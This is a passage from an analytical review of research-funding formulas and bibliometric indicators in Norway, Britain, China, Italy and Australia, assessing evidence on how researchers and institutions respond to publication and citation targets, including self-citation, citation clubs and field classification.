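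Her remaining objection still holds. The government intended the formula to reward quality, but it paid for quantity. That is a good reason to call the formula badly designed, even if Australian research improved while it was in force.

### Norway's two levels

Norway designed its publication indicator to avoid what Butler had described. Committees of academics sorted journals and book publishers into two levels. Level 2 was for the leading journals and publishers in each subject, and together they could account for at most about a fifth of the subject's publications. An article earned one point at level 1 and three at level 2, divided among the authors' institutions. If one of four authors on a level 2 article worked at the University of Oslo, Oslo received 0.75 points.

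The weights remove the incentive to write easy papers only if a level 2 article takes less than three times as much work as a level 1 article. A researcher who could write four level 1 articles in the time it takes to get one article into a leading level 2 journal would still earn more points from the four.

The Norwegian publication indicator first affected university budgets in 2006. Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, report that it allocated about 2 per cent of the sector's funds. Between 2004 and 2012, total publication points rose by 82 per cent, and Norwegian papers in the Web of Science, the successor to the ISI indexes, rose by 69 per cent. The growth in Web of Science papers had begun before the indicator was introduced, and research funding also increased sharply, but points grew considerably faster than resources.

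Most of the response seems to have come from people and departments that had published little before. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a year almost tripled, while research staff increased by about a fifth. Some of the increase in publishing researchers may reflect better records. If their number had tripled while their average points fell by only 9 per cent, as reported in the evaluation, total points would have more than doubled. The database began to include hospitals and research institutes in 2008, which might explain the mismatch.

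Aagaard and colleagues found no sign that researchers were splitting studies into smaller papers. Citation impact was stable, though fairly low by international standards, so the indicator did not visibly improve research either. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences shifted moderately away from publishing in Norwegian, although the number of publications in Norwegian still grew.

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared these results with Butler's. Norwegian output rose, impact held steady and papers did not shift to the least cited journals. Schneider and his colleagues concluded that a count weighted by journal level had different effects from Australia's unweighted one. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations, also treats the weighting as the important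 difference.

Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, replied that the article's own evidence contradicted its conclusion. The comparison between Australia and Norway depends on who is right about Australia. If impact rose there under an unweighted count, Norway may not have needed its two levels to avoid a fall in impact. The countries also differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the weights.

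These cases share a large response to small sums. Aagaard and colleagues found that Norwegian output grew steadily while the money attached to each point fell considerably. Within universities, however, managers set targets for individual researchers, published comparisons and used points to allocate research resources. The indicator's designers had warned against judging individuals by it. This looks like the kind of reactivity Espeland and Sauder found in law schools, where a published comparison was enough to change what people did. In the terms of Frankel and Kartik's model, a lecturer's reward for an extra point was probably much larger than the national budget suggests.

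The levels also required a great deal of classification. Many Norwegian researchers and managers told the evaluators that the process for choosing level 2 journals was opaque and sometimes open to special interests. Even the limit of one fifth depends on which publications make up the total. The national committee in charge of the indicator explains in *Referat fra møte 12. september 2025* (2025) that it uses a fifth of world output in subjects where the Scopus database covers most journals, as it does in rheumatology. Scopus covers only 16 per cent of the journals in Nordic studies, so in subjects like that the committee has relied on what Norwegians publish.

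Norway no longer funds universities by this indicator. Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024), a notice from the national register of journals and publishers, announced that publication points would stop counting towards university funding in 2025, so points for work published in 2023 earned universities nothing. The 2026 budget proposal, Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Orientering om forslag til statsbudsjettet 2026 for universitet og høgskular*, ties result-based funding to course credits, doctorates and the share of students who finish on time. Universities must still report their publications, and the points still affect funding for research institutes and hospitals.

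Removing the payments might show what effect they had. The University of Bergen (2025) reported that its points per academic post in 2024 were the lowest since 2011, though it did not see quite the same decline at every university. It listed longer author lists, the pandemic and tight finances among the possible causes. Output had already weakened over two or three years, and researchers whose managers still look at points may not have noticed that the payments had stopped.

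### Britain's moving target

In Australia and Norway, publication counts rewarded the same kind of output for years, so their effects are hard to separate from ordinary growth. In Britain, however, the RAE's criteria changed between rounds. Universities had to report total publication counts for the 1992 exercise, and British scientists substantially increased their output of articles in the years before it. The funding bodies then announced that the 1996 exercise would put quality ahead of quantity, and scientists gradually published more in journals with relatively high citation impact.

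Between 1997 and 2000 the pattern changed again as universities raised the number of staff who counted as active researchers, apparently by encouraging them to work together, or at least to put their names on each other's papers. The staff's joint productivity did not increase. If two researchers write two papers each and add each other as authors, each can list four papers, but their joint output is still four.

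British publishing changed direction when the evaluation rules did, which steady growth in science cannot easily explain. This is good evidence of a response to the rules, but it covers only three rounds and has no comparison group. Someone who already knows the rules and looks for a matching pattern before each round will also probably find one. The link between the rules and the shift towards co-authorship is the least clear, because scientists in many countries were collaborating more.

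That shift is also the closest any of these national cases comes to a loss of information. If universities added names without adding research, the number of active researchers became a worse guide to how much research a department did. Publication records do not show whether the new co-authors really contributed. They also do not show harm, since Britain's overall citation impact rose slightly over the period.

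### Cash for papers in China

Chinese universities paid researchers directly for publishing papers. Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying US$25 for each paper in the Web of Science. Nanjing then led Chinese universities in such papers for seven years in a row, and other universities copied its policy. In *Publish or impoverish*, Quan, Chen and Shu (2017) collected 168 payment policies from 100 universities, covering the natural sciences, engineering and medicine from 1999 to 2016.

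The payments ranged from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. On average, a first author earned $43,783 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* in 2016, up from $26,212 in 2008. A professor's average salary was about $8,600 a year, adjusted for China's lower prices, so the largest payment was worth more than 19 years' pay. Most policies paid only the first author, which may have discouraged the sharing of authorship seen in Britain but gave colleagues a reason to compete for first place on the author list.

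Universities gradually switched from paying a flat rate to paying by journal rank. By 2013 most used a ranking from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that put only the top 5 per cent of journals in each discipline in the first tier and half of the discipline's journals in the fourth. *PLOS ONE* was in the first tier of the usual international ranking but the third tier of the Chinese one. A paper there earned about $980 in 2016, and would presumably have earned more at a university that used the international tiers. Zhejiang University raised its payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015, while it cut the payment for one in a minor library science journal from $525 to nothing.

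Ordinary universities had smaller budgets than elite ones but paid more for papers, which they needed to move up the rankings. In 2016 they offered an average of $1,661 for a *PLOS ONE* paper, while the most elite group offered $401. A national average therefore does not show how much incentives differed, or that the highest payments were at the institutions that probably had the least capacity for expensive research.

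A crystallographer at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal by repeatedly finding new crystal structures in his laboratory and reporting them. He collected more than half of all the bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. Quan and colleagues regard this as displacement of goals, since longer projects would have earned him less. It also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of people who put their effort into the task that pays. The structures may still have been correct and useful to other chemists. If so, the harm lies in the research he did not do, which nobody can observe.

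Quan and colleagues call the bonuses successful because China's international output grew enormously. But they did not test whether universities that paid more published more, and other causes could account for the growth. Between 1995 and 2013, Chinese papers in the Web of Science increased almost 18-fold, while spending on research and development increased about 34-fold. Corrections to Chinese papers rose much faster than output, from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, but corrections include honest mistakes, and the rise may mean that authors became more careful. The study documents the incentives very well. It is plausible that researchers responded to them, and a few individual cases are striking, but the size of the response is unknown, as is the extent of any harm or loss of information.

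In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying individuals and departments for papers in the Science Citation Index, as part of a wider attempt to reduce the role of such papers in hiring and promotion. National publication totals since then are poor evidence of the bonuses' effect, because the pandemic disrupted laboratories in the same months and the change in promotion rules could have affected output on its own.

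A better test would compare universities that had different payment policies before 2020. Zhejiang had stopped paying for papers in lower-ranked journals years earlier, while many ordinary universities still paid well for them. If bonuses were producing these papers, their number should have fallen after 2020 mainly at the universities that were still paying. A similar fall at Zhejiang would suggest that the pandemic or the new promotion rules caused it.

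## Citations as a target

Researchers and editors have more control over citation counts than it seems. Citations appeal to evaluators who have seen the effects of tying money to publication counts, because they look harder to manufacture than papers when other people decide whether to cite a researcher's work.

### Ways to raise a citation score

The simplest way to raise a citation count is to cite your own work. A paper that builds on its author's earlier results should cite them, and Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) note in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* that authors who leave out their earlier work also risk accusations of self-plagiarism. But some self-citations contribute nothing to the paper, and citation databases count those too.

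A few self-citations can raise an h-index substantially. Suppose a chemist has seven papers with 20, 12, 9, 6, 6, 5 and 5 citations. Her h-index is 5, because at least five of her papers have five or more citations, but only five have six or more. She then writes two new papers. The first cites her four least cited papers, and the second cites the two that still have only six citations. All seven old papers now have at least seven citations, so her h-index is 7. The six references raised her h-index by 40 per cent but her total citations by less than 10 per cent.

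An evaluator can subtract self-citations, but researchers can also agree to cite each other. If ten people each publish an article that cites one paper by each of the other nine, everyone gains nine citations without citing themselves. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, call such groups citation clubs and point out that checking only individual self-citation rates will not reveal a well-hidden one. An analyst who notices heavy citing within a group still cannot easily tell whether it is a club or a set of specialists who read each other's work.

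*Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) presents software that separates citations by co-authors and other close contacts from citations by strangers, and lists ways to defeat it. Researchers could publish under several versions of their name to hide who their co-authors are, or exchange citations with people outside the network the software detects. They might also stop citing relevant work by their co-authors, which would improve their scores but make their papers less useful to readers.

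Other citations come from pressure. Reviewers and editors who decide whether an article is published can ask its author to add references, and the author has little reason to refuse. Reviewers gain citations to their own papers, while editors can raise their journal's impact factor. In the earlier example, a journal's 100 items from the previous two years received 300 citations, for an impact factor of 3. If the editor persuades 50 authors to add two references each to those items, the impact factor rises to 4. References to the journal's older articles would not raise it, so a request for references to recent articles is especially suspicious.

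Editors can also raise an impact factor by changing which items count as articles. The official calculation includes citations to everything in the journal but divides them only by the number of articles and reviews, leaving out editorials and letters. Suppose 20 of the 100 items are short commentaries that count as articles. If the journal gets them reclassified as editorial material, the same 300 citations are divided by 80, and the impact factor rises from 3 to 3.75 with no change in the journal's contents or readers.

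### Italy's promotion thresholds

Italy offers unusually good evidence on citation targets, because its rules changed at a known time and rewarded citations in some fields but not others. A 2010 law required anyone seeking promotion to associate or full professor to obtain a national qualification first, and the government published the criteria in June 2012. In the natural sciences, medicine and most of engineering, the criteria were the number of journal articles, the number of citations and a version of the h-index that favours recent work. Candidates generally had to beat the median for people already in the post on two of these three measures, and therefore on at least one that depended on citations. Self-citations counted. In law, economics and most of the humanities, the criteria covered only publications.

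The government was responding to decades of complaints that Italian professors rigged competitions for their favourites. A numerical threshold would at least exclude candidates who had published very little.

Baccini and his colleagues compared Italy with the ten other G10 countries. They measured what they call inwardness, the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. This includes self-citations and any exchanges within a national citation club. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6 per cent for papers published in 2000 to 30.7 per cent for those from 2016, with most of the rise in the second half of the period.

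| Rise in inwardness (percentage points) | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| G10 average | 1.2 | 4.0 |

International collaboration can also raise inwardness. If Italian and French researchers write a paper together and a French team later cites it, the citation counts as domestic for both countries. But Italy collaborated less than most countries in the group, and its collaboration did not suddenly increase. Baccini and his colleagues also considered whether Italian researchers had narrowed their work to topics that mainly interested other Italians. They found it implausible that this would happen in most fields at once, in one country, just as the rules changed. They concluded that the most likely explanation was strategic self-citation and citation clubs. This is an argument by elimination,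 so it depends on whether they considered every alternative.

Italy's inwardness accelerated around 2010, before the criteria came out, but Baccini and colleagues have a good explanation for the timing. Inwardness is calculated by the cited paper's publication year, so a self-citation written in 2013 can raise the figure for 2010.

Italy had the largest increase in the G10 in 23 of 27 fields, including economics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities, where promotion did not depend on citations. The database covers the social sciences and the arts and humanities poorly, and it sorts papers rather than people, so an engineer's article in an economics journal counts as economics. Still, a rise in fields with and without citation thresholds suggests that the thresholds were not the only cause. Italy had also begun a national research assessment in 2011 that relied heavily on citation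 indicators.

The 2019 study also had a technical flaw, which two of its three authors later corrected. It counted all citations up to 2016, so papers from 2000 had about 17 years to collect them and papers from 2016 had at most one. Self-citations tend to arrive early, so they make up more of the total for recent papers. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) gave every paper the same two-year period and extended the comparison to 50 countries. With this correction, the share of domestic citations fell over time in most countries, but Italy was still the only G10 country with an abnormal trend. Italy also had the highest rate in the G10 at the end of the period on a narrower measure that counted only authors citing themselves.

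Eleven other countries also had abnormal trends, including Indonesia, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Baccini and Petrovich found that all of them had introduced direct or indirect rewards for citations. But they reviewed only the abnormal countries' policies, so their study does not show how many of the other 38 offered similar rewards without the same result. China, where universities paid generously for papers, had a mixed record. Between 1996 and 2018, the share of citations from Chinese papers rose by 24 percentage points, while the share from authors citing themselves fell by 22.

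### Who cited themselves more

National totals cannot show whether the people who needed citations were the ones who changed how they cited. *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) followed 886 Italian scientists in four disciplines from 2002 to 2014. Genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering had citation thresholds, while applied economics did not.

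According to their summary for a London School of Economics blog, *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, assistant professors' self-citations rose by 179 per cent in managerial engineering, 73 per cent in psychiatry and 33 per cent in genetics. The managerial engineering figure is so high partly because researchers in that discipline had rarely cited themselves, and it represents less than one extra self-citation per article. Full professors of managerial engineering, who had no promotion left to seek, increased their self-citations by 43 per cent. In all three disciplines, the growth was stronger among less cited scientists. Self-citations did not increase significantly in applied economics.

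This is roughly what we would expect if scientists were responding to the thresholds. Comparing disciplines also controls for anything that affected all Italian academics, such as longer reference lists. But the comparison includes only one discipline without thresholds, and applied economists might differ from geneticists in other ways.

Abramo and his colleagues thought three fields out of 109 were too few to support general conclusions. They studied 15,037 professors, all in fields with citation thresholds, and compared 2008–2012 with 2013–2017. The average paper contained 1.74 self-citations in the first period and 2.00 in the second. Some increase was natural, because researchers accumulate papers that they can cite. After allowing for this, the number of co-authors and how specialised each professor was, they estimated that self-citations rose by 9.5 per cent after the thresholds were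 introduced. On a base of 1.74, that is about one extra self-citation in every six papers.

They also divided the professors by what they still had to gain.

| Position after the first round of qualification | Rise in self-citation |
|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors who had not qualified | 15.0% |
| Full professors | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors who had qualified for associate posts | 4.2% |
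| Associate professors who had qualified for full professorships | 3.3% |

Self-citations increased most among people who still needed to qualify and least among those who had already qualified for the top rank. Full professors are a partial exception. Some had to pass thresholds to sit on the committees, and many probably wrote papers with junior colleagues who needed citations.

The table may exaggerate the effect of the incentive. Before the reform, candidates who later qualified had cited themselves more than the rest. Since self-citations helped candidates qualify, the first round would have favoured those who happened to have an unusually high number at the time. Some would then have returned to their normal level, making their later growth look small.

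### Judging the Italian dispute

Abramo and colleagues drew a milder conclusion than Baccini's team. They stressed that 41 per cent of professors had not increased their self-citation rate, and that only 22 of 14,259 showed an extreme jump. They also said that their data could not distinguish gaming from greater care in crediting one's own work. Both points are fair, but they also denied that there had been a systematic increase, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in every discipline and at every rank. We should expect a small response by many people when an extra reference is easy to add and a page full of them would attract an editor's attention.

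D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, examined about 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists, including 2,303 Italians. Most of the Italians cited themselves about as much as their counterparts in France, Germany and Japan. But 2.1 per cent of the Italians cited themselves at least as often as everyone else cited them, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 per cent in the five other countries. Scientists on this list had little need for more citations to win promotion. D'Antuono and Ciavarella suspected that any rise was concentrated among less cited researchers, and Seeber and his colleagues found it there.

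These studies agree more than their titles suggest. Italian scientists cited themselves more after Italy introduced the thresholds, and the increase was generally larger among those with more to gain. The average increase was modest, and an unknown part of it was legitimate.

The evidence for citation clubs is much weaker. Abramo's team counted only authors citing themselves, so they could not tell whether clubs existed. Italy's inwardness was about 22.4 per cent in 2008. Even if all those domestic citations had been self-citations, a 9.5 per cent increase in them would, by a rough calculation, have raised inwardness by only 1.6 points, to about 24.1 per cent. Italy's actual rise exceeded the G10 average by 4.3 points. Clubs could explain the rest, but so could more frequent citing between former co-authors, or the flaws in the measure.

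None of these studies tested whether citations became a worse guide to quality. If everyone had gamed their citations equally, the order of candidates would have changed little, but some of the 41 per cent who did not may have lost out to people who did. We do not know how many candidates passed only because they had cited themselves.

The thresholds may also have done some good. In a separate study, Abramo and D'Angelo reported that far fewer unproductive researchers were promoted after the reform.

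### The h-index and scientific awards

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) tested directly whether citation scores had lost information by comparing them with awards, from Nobel Prizes to membership of national academies. They matched 4,000 highly cited researchers, 1,000 each from biology, computer science, economics and physics, to 1,848 awards. They collected citation records from both Scopus and Google Scholar. The Scopus records alone covered 1.3 million articles and 102 million citations.

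For each year, they ranked the researchers by h-index and by the number of awards won so far, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their main statistic, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the rankings put every pair of researchers in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. They did the same for h-frac, a version of the h-index that divides each paper's citations by its number of authors.

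| Agreement with awards (Kendall's tau) | Earlier | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| h-index, physics (Scopus) | 0.34 (2010) | 0.00 |
| h-index, average of all fields and both databases | 0.27 (1989) | 0.16 |
| h-frac, average of all fields and both databases | 0.28 (1989) | 0.32 |

In physics, the h-index's correlation with awards stayed about the same for two decades, then fell to zero in nine years. The h-index also became worse at predicting future awards. Averaged over the four fields, its correlation with the awards researchers held five years later fell from 0.32 for 2004 to 0.24 for 2014.

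Two explanations fit this pattern: universities began to use the h-index in hiring and promotion soon after it appeared in 2005, as Strathern's sentence would suggest, and the number of co-authors grew, which could have the same effect even if nobody gamed the measure. Papers by the highly cited physicists had an average of 121 co-authors in 2004 and 952 in 2019. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, whose largest experiments list thousands of physicists on each paper, began its main research programme in 2010. When 3,000 people each receive full credit for the same papers, their h-indices rise together and are of little use for judging any one of them.

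The results for h-frac support this explanation. A paper with 600 citations gives each of three authors a credit of 200, but each of 3,000 authors a credit of only 0.2. The decline disappears when credit is divided this way. Giant collaborations explain only part of the decline, however. When Koltun and Hafner repeated the analysis without researchers who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, the h-index still declined markedly. They attribute the decline to a broader change in authorship, of which giant collaborations are the extreme case.

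The h-index may have contributed to that change, since a researcher can add a colleague's name to a paper without losing any credit. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) describes people who pay to be listed as authors on papers that often have little scientific value. But research has also become more collaborative for other reasons, such as the cost of equipment. Koltun and Hafner showed that the h-index had become less informative, but they did not try to determine whether its use as a target was the reason.

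Comparing countries where the h-index counts towards promotion with countries where it does not could help show whether its use as a target made author lists longer. If it did, author lists should have grown faster in the first group, even among researchers doing the same kind of work. The good record of h-frac does not help answer this question, because hardly anyone had a reason to game it. If universities adopted h-frac, senior researchers could raise their scores by leaving junior colleagues off their papers.

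Awards are also an imperfect standard. They often come decades after the work, and committees may consider citations when choosing winners, which would make citation scores seem more accurate than they are. All the researchers in the sample were highly cited, and three quarters of them had no award on the list, so the h-index may still work better among physicists in general.

### Why mathematics was an easy target

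Clarivate, the company that owns the Web of Science, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers. In November 2023 it left out mathematics. David Pendlebury, head of research analysis at Clarivate's Institute for Scientific Information, explained that mathematics consists of many small specialities and its papers receive few citations, so a small increase can distort the results for the whole field. He said this made mathematics "more vulnerable to strategies to optimize status and rewards" through manipulated publications and citations (quoted in Karandikar, 2026, *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics*).

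The list compares researchers only with others in their field, so the number of citations they need depends on the field. Suppose a paper needs 200 citations to stand out in biology but only 30 in mathematics. Thirty people who each add one reference can make an obscure mathematics paper stand out, but they would give a biology paper only 15 per cent of the citations it needs. Comparing mathematicians only with each other is fairer to them, but it also makes their field easier to manipulate.

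Karandikar reads Clarivate's decision to remove the mathematics category as an admission that manipulation happens, and suggests that other sciences are vulnerable too. Pendlebury's reasoning partly supports him, since any field with few citations would have the same weakness. The decision protected Clarivate's list from manipulators, but it also removed every mathematician who had earned a place honestly.

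The International Mathematical Union and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics set up a working group on these problems. Its report, *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, appeared in 2025. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (Schubotz and Solovej, 2025) summarises the findings for European mathematicians, and Schubotz also co-wrote the report. Besides the gaming of citation scores, the report covers predatory journals, which charge authors and publish almost anything, and paper mills, which sell manuscripts or places on an author list. These businesses can also supply citations, because even a worthless paper has a reference list, and every reference counts as a citation if a database covers the journal.

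According to Karandikar, the working group wants mathematicians to give such scores little or no weight when judging people or institutions. Schubotz and Solovej also ask editors and reviewers to report irregularities, and recommend zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical publications, as a guide to which journals are sound. That would help an author who is unsure about an invitation to publish. But if universities required publication in journals that zbMATH Open covers, getting into the database would become a target for predatory publishers.

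### Bought affiliations and university rankings

Clarivate's list also affects universities. The number of highly cited researchers makes up 20 per cent of a university's score in the Shanghai ranking, one of the best-known international tables. Each researcher counts towards the university they name as their main employer, so a university can improve its position by paying a listed scientist to name it, even if the scientist's laboratory, students and daily work stay elsewhere.

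Baccini and Petrovich note that critics objected early on to Saudi universities that gave affiliations to highly cited outside scientists to improve their rankings. Some of these arrangements may lead to real teaching or joint research. When they don't, the university gets credit in the ranking for work done elsewhere, and applicants who rely on the ranking will expect to find scientists who are rarely there. A university that recruits the same scientist along with the laboratory rises just as far in the ranking, but also becomes stronger.

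Manipulated citations can have a similar effect. The mathematicians' working group pointed out that in Clarivate's 2019 figures, the university with the most highly cited mathematicians was in Taiwan and did not teach mathematics as a subject. A place on the list should be a sign of influence among mathematicians, so this result is good evidence that the list had become a less reliable sign of that influence, at least in mathematics.

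Governments have often passed the pressure from rankings down to individuals. Russia launched a project in 2012 to get five universities into the world's top hundred, and the project's council monitored the universities' publication and citation counts. One of Malaysia's targets was to raise the percentage of academic staff with at least 100 citations. In 2017 Indonesia introduced a national index that combined papers, citations and the h-index, and used it in decisions about grants, promotions and salaries. Several of the top scorers had cited themselves excessively, published many papers in poor journals or joined networks of scientists who cited each other.

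All three countries are among the twelve with abnormal self-citation trends. This supports the idea that researchers respond to such policies, but it does not show how far manipulation has raised universities in the rankings. Karandikar wrote in 2026 that misuse of these scores was still growing at an alarming pace, but he gave no rate. A ranking organisation could estimate the effect better by recalculating its rankings, counting each scientist only where they mainly work and excluding citations from journals known to sell them. The universities that fell furthest would be those that had gained most from bought affiliations and citations.

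## Field categories in citation scores and funding formulas

Self-citation and citation clubs raise a paper's citation count. To compare papers from different subjects, evaluators divide that count by an average for the paper's field, so the score also depends on which field the paper is assigned to. Funding formulas use categories in a similar way to divide a fixed budget among subjects.

### Dividing by the field

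The normalised score of a paper is

score = citations received / citations expected

The expected number of citations is the average for comparable papers. *Metrics over Merit* (Ismailov, 2025) gives this formula for the two best-known versions, one based on Scopus and one on the Web of Science.

The statistician's paper with twelve citations, for example, scored 12/6, or 2.0, in mathematics and 12/24, or 0.5, in medicine. The score for a person, department or country is usually the mean over all their papers. If the statistician's other three papers score 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, her mean is 1.2 with the first paper in mathematics and 0.83 with it in medicine. Moving that one paper from mathematics to medicine takes her from above the world average to below it, with no change in her citations.

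Fields need different averages because their citation habits differ. Van Eck, Waltman and colleagues (2012) point out in *Citation analysis may severely underestimate the impact of clinical research* that molecular biologists write much longer reference lists than mathematicians, and that average citations per paper can differ more than tenfold between fields. They doubt that a field's size affects its average much, since a larger field produces more citations but also has more papers to receive them.

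Moving papers between fields changes other people's scores too. Suppose mathematics has 100 papers averaging six citations, and medicine has 100 averaging 24. A database company moves a statistics journal, with 20 papers of twelve citations each, from mathematics to medicine. The average in mathematics falls to 4.5, so the score of a remaining paper with six citations rises from 1.0 to 1.33. The average in medicine falls to 22, so the score of a medical paper with 24 citations rises from 1.0 to 1.09. The statistics papers' scores drop from 2.0 to 0.55.

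Field-normalised citation scores are scaled so that the papers in every field average exactly 1. Normalisation therefore assumes that the average paper in mathematics is as good as the average paper in medicine. Within a field, it assumes that every difference in citations is a difference in impact. Which assumption applies to two papers depends on whether they are classified in the same field.

Taking the mean also penalizes researchers for publishing papers that score below their current average. Ismailov imagines a researcher with ten papers, three that score 2 and seven that score 0.1, for a mean of 0.67. A colleague who co-wrote only the three higher-scoring papers has a mean of 2. Azerbaijan's State Agency for Science and Higher Education gives such means the most weight when it scores researchers, so a new article in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected mathematics journals,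 can lower its author's total until someone cites it.

Ismailov's article is partly satire. He predicts that researchers will publish less and avoid topics that attract citations slowly, but he offers no data on whether they do. He also complains that the score does not distinguish a paper nobody has cited yet from one not worth citing. This complaint is only partly fair, because a new paper is compared with others from the same year. If those papers average 0.2 citations so far, a single citation gives a score of 5. New papers make a researcher's mean score erratic, but they lower it consistently only if the researcher's work attracts citations more slowly than the rest of their field.

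### How a paper gets its field

The big databases mostly classify journals, and each paper takes its journal's categories. Wang and Waltman (2015), in *Large-Scale Analysis of the Accuracy of the Journal Classification Systems*, counted about 250 categories in the Web of Science and just over 300 detailed ones in Scopus. A journal can belong to several categories, and the *Journal of Gambling Studies* had the most, with 27 in Scopus. Staff at the Web of Science originally assigned journals by hand and later used an algorithm they never published. Wang and Waltman found no account of how Scopus had built its system.

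Analysts can also classify papers individually, by grouping those that cite each other or by comparing the words in their titles and abstracts. Both methods can place an article from a general journal such as *PLOS ONE*, whose own category doesn't indicate the article's subject. Someone still has to choose how fine the groups should be, because broad groups mix fields with different citation habits and narrow ones compare a paper only with closely related work. A paper alone in its group would score exactly 1, however many citations it had.

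To check the journal categories, Wang and Waltman used citations between 2010 and 2014. For each journal and category they calculated

r = n / t

Here t is the number of citations the journal gives to and receives from other journals, and n is the number of those that involve journals in the category. A journal's assignment to a category looks doubtful if its r with that category is very low. The table shows how many journals had at least one doubtful category at three cutoffs for r.

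| Highest r that counts as doubtful | Web of Science journals | Scopus journals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 35% |
| 0.20 | 35% | 56% |

The opposite mistake was much rarer. Only 0.8 per cent of Web of Science journals and 1.4 per cent of Scopus journals had an r of at least 0.6 with a category they had not been assigned to. Economics was missing the most such journals in both databases, with 15 in the Web of Science and 55 in Scopus.

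One Web of Science journal, the *Australian Journal of Management*, failed both tests. It was listed under management, but its r was 0.07 with that category and 0.74 with business finance. Wang and Waltman suspect that the classifiers relied on its title. Scopus had 32 journals that failed both tests, including *Cooperation and Conflict*, an international relations journal that it listed under strategy and management.

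A journal counted in these percentages is not necessarily misclassified. In Scopus, 21 of the 22 paediatrics journals in the test had a doubtful link to paediatrics, but a journal about children's hearts belongs there even if its authors mostly cite cardiologists. A journal in a small category also has fewer journals there to exchange citations with. Wang and Waltman call their results strong signals of misclassification and leave the final judgement to experts. However, they had to exclude journals with under 100 citations, which made up 24 per cent of those in Scopus and included many in the humanities or in languages other than English. Even when a category suits a journal, it may not suit every paper in it.

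For anyone who uses the scores to allocate money, the importance of a classification error depends on how much it changes the expected number of citations. Confusing two branches of chemistry may hardly matter, but classifying statistics as medicine would cut the scores in the earlier example to a quarter of their value.

### Surgeons and laboratory scientists

Even a correct category can mislead if it contains groups with different citation habits. Van Eck and his colleagues looked for such groups in 32 medical categories of the Web of Science and discussed three in detail: heart research, clinical neurology and surgery. For each category, software selected the 2,000 most characteristic terms from the titles and abstracts of papers published between 2006 and 2010. It placed terms close together on a map if they often occurred in the same papers, and coloured each term by the average normalised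 score of the papers that used it.

Terms from basic and diagnostic research tended to lie on one side of the maps and have high scores, while those from clinical intervention, especially surgery, tended to lie on the other side and have low scores. Some research areas received two or even three times as many citations per paper as others in the same category.

Suppose half the papers in a neurology category come from laboratories and average 15 citations, and half come from surgeons and average five. The category's average is ten, so a surgical paper with ten citations scores 1.0, despite having twice the surgical average, while an average laboratory paper scores 1.5. With separate categories, the surgical paper would score 2.0 and the laboratory paper 1.0. Sharing a category therefore halves the surgeons' scores and raises the laboratory scientists' scores by half. A hospital could improve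 its normalised score by replacing surgeons who do research with laboratory scientists, even if the surgeons were better researchers.

Whether this understates the value of surgical research depends on why surgeons receive fewer citations. The laboratory papers might be better. But many readers of a paper on surgical technique perform operations and write no papers, so citation databases record little of its influence. This seems likely to explain at least part of the gap, though the maps do not test it.

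An earlier study by Opthof found that clinical papers in heart research received more citations than basic ones. Van Eck and his colleagues reproduced his result and concluded that the few journals he had chosen were unrepresentative. A later analysis, *The citation disadvantage of clinical research* (2019), also found that clinical papers generally received fewer citations and were less likely to become hits. It suggests that citation-based evaluation may discourage scientists from turning laboratory discoveries into treatments. That would harm medicine, but the study's evidence is about citations and does not show that scientists changed their plans.

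Splitting each category into basic and clinical research would help some surgeons, but the two have no clear boundary. On the map of heart research, work on clogged arteries runs from studies of damaged blood vessels, through cholesterol drugs, to bypass operations. A boundary anywhere in that range would score closely related papers on different scales, and an author whose paper fell near it could raise the paper's score by rewriting the abstract to move it into the other category.

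### Choosing a field code in Australia

Australia gave universities some say in which field their papers were assigned to. Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), a national evaluation that ran in 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018, rated each university separately in each field. According to the *Consultation Paper* for a later review of ERA, official field of research codes defined these fields, and the discipline determined whether assessors relied mainly on citations or peer review.

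In *FoRs and the Alleged “Gaming” of ERA* (2013), Michelle Duryea, a research manager at Edith Cowan University who had helped to develop the original ERA rules, explained that a university could divide an output among up to three codes. For a journal article, it normally had to use the codes assigned to the journal in an official list, but it could choose another code if at least 66 per cent of the content belonged under it. In 2015, each code had to receive at least 20 per cent of an output, according to the glossary in the Australian Research Council's *State of Australian University Research 2015–16*.

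In fields that used citations, the rules also required a university to have at least 50 indexed articles over six years to receive a rating. Suppose a university has 60 articles in a field where its work is weak. If it can justify coding 11 of them to other fields, 49 remain and the field is recorded as "not assessed" instead of receiving a poor rating. Splitting 22 articles equally between this field and a neighbouring one has the same effect. A university can also move well-cited papers into a field it wants to promote.

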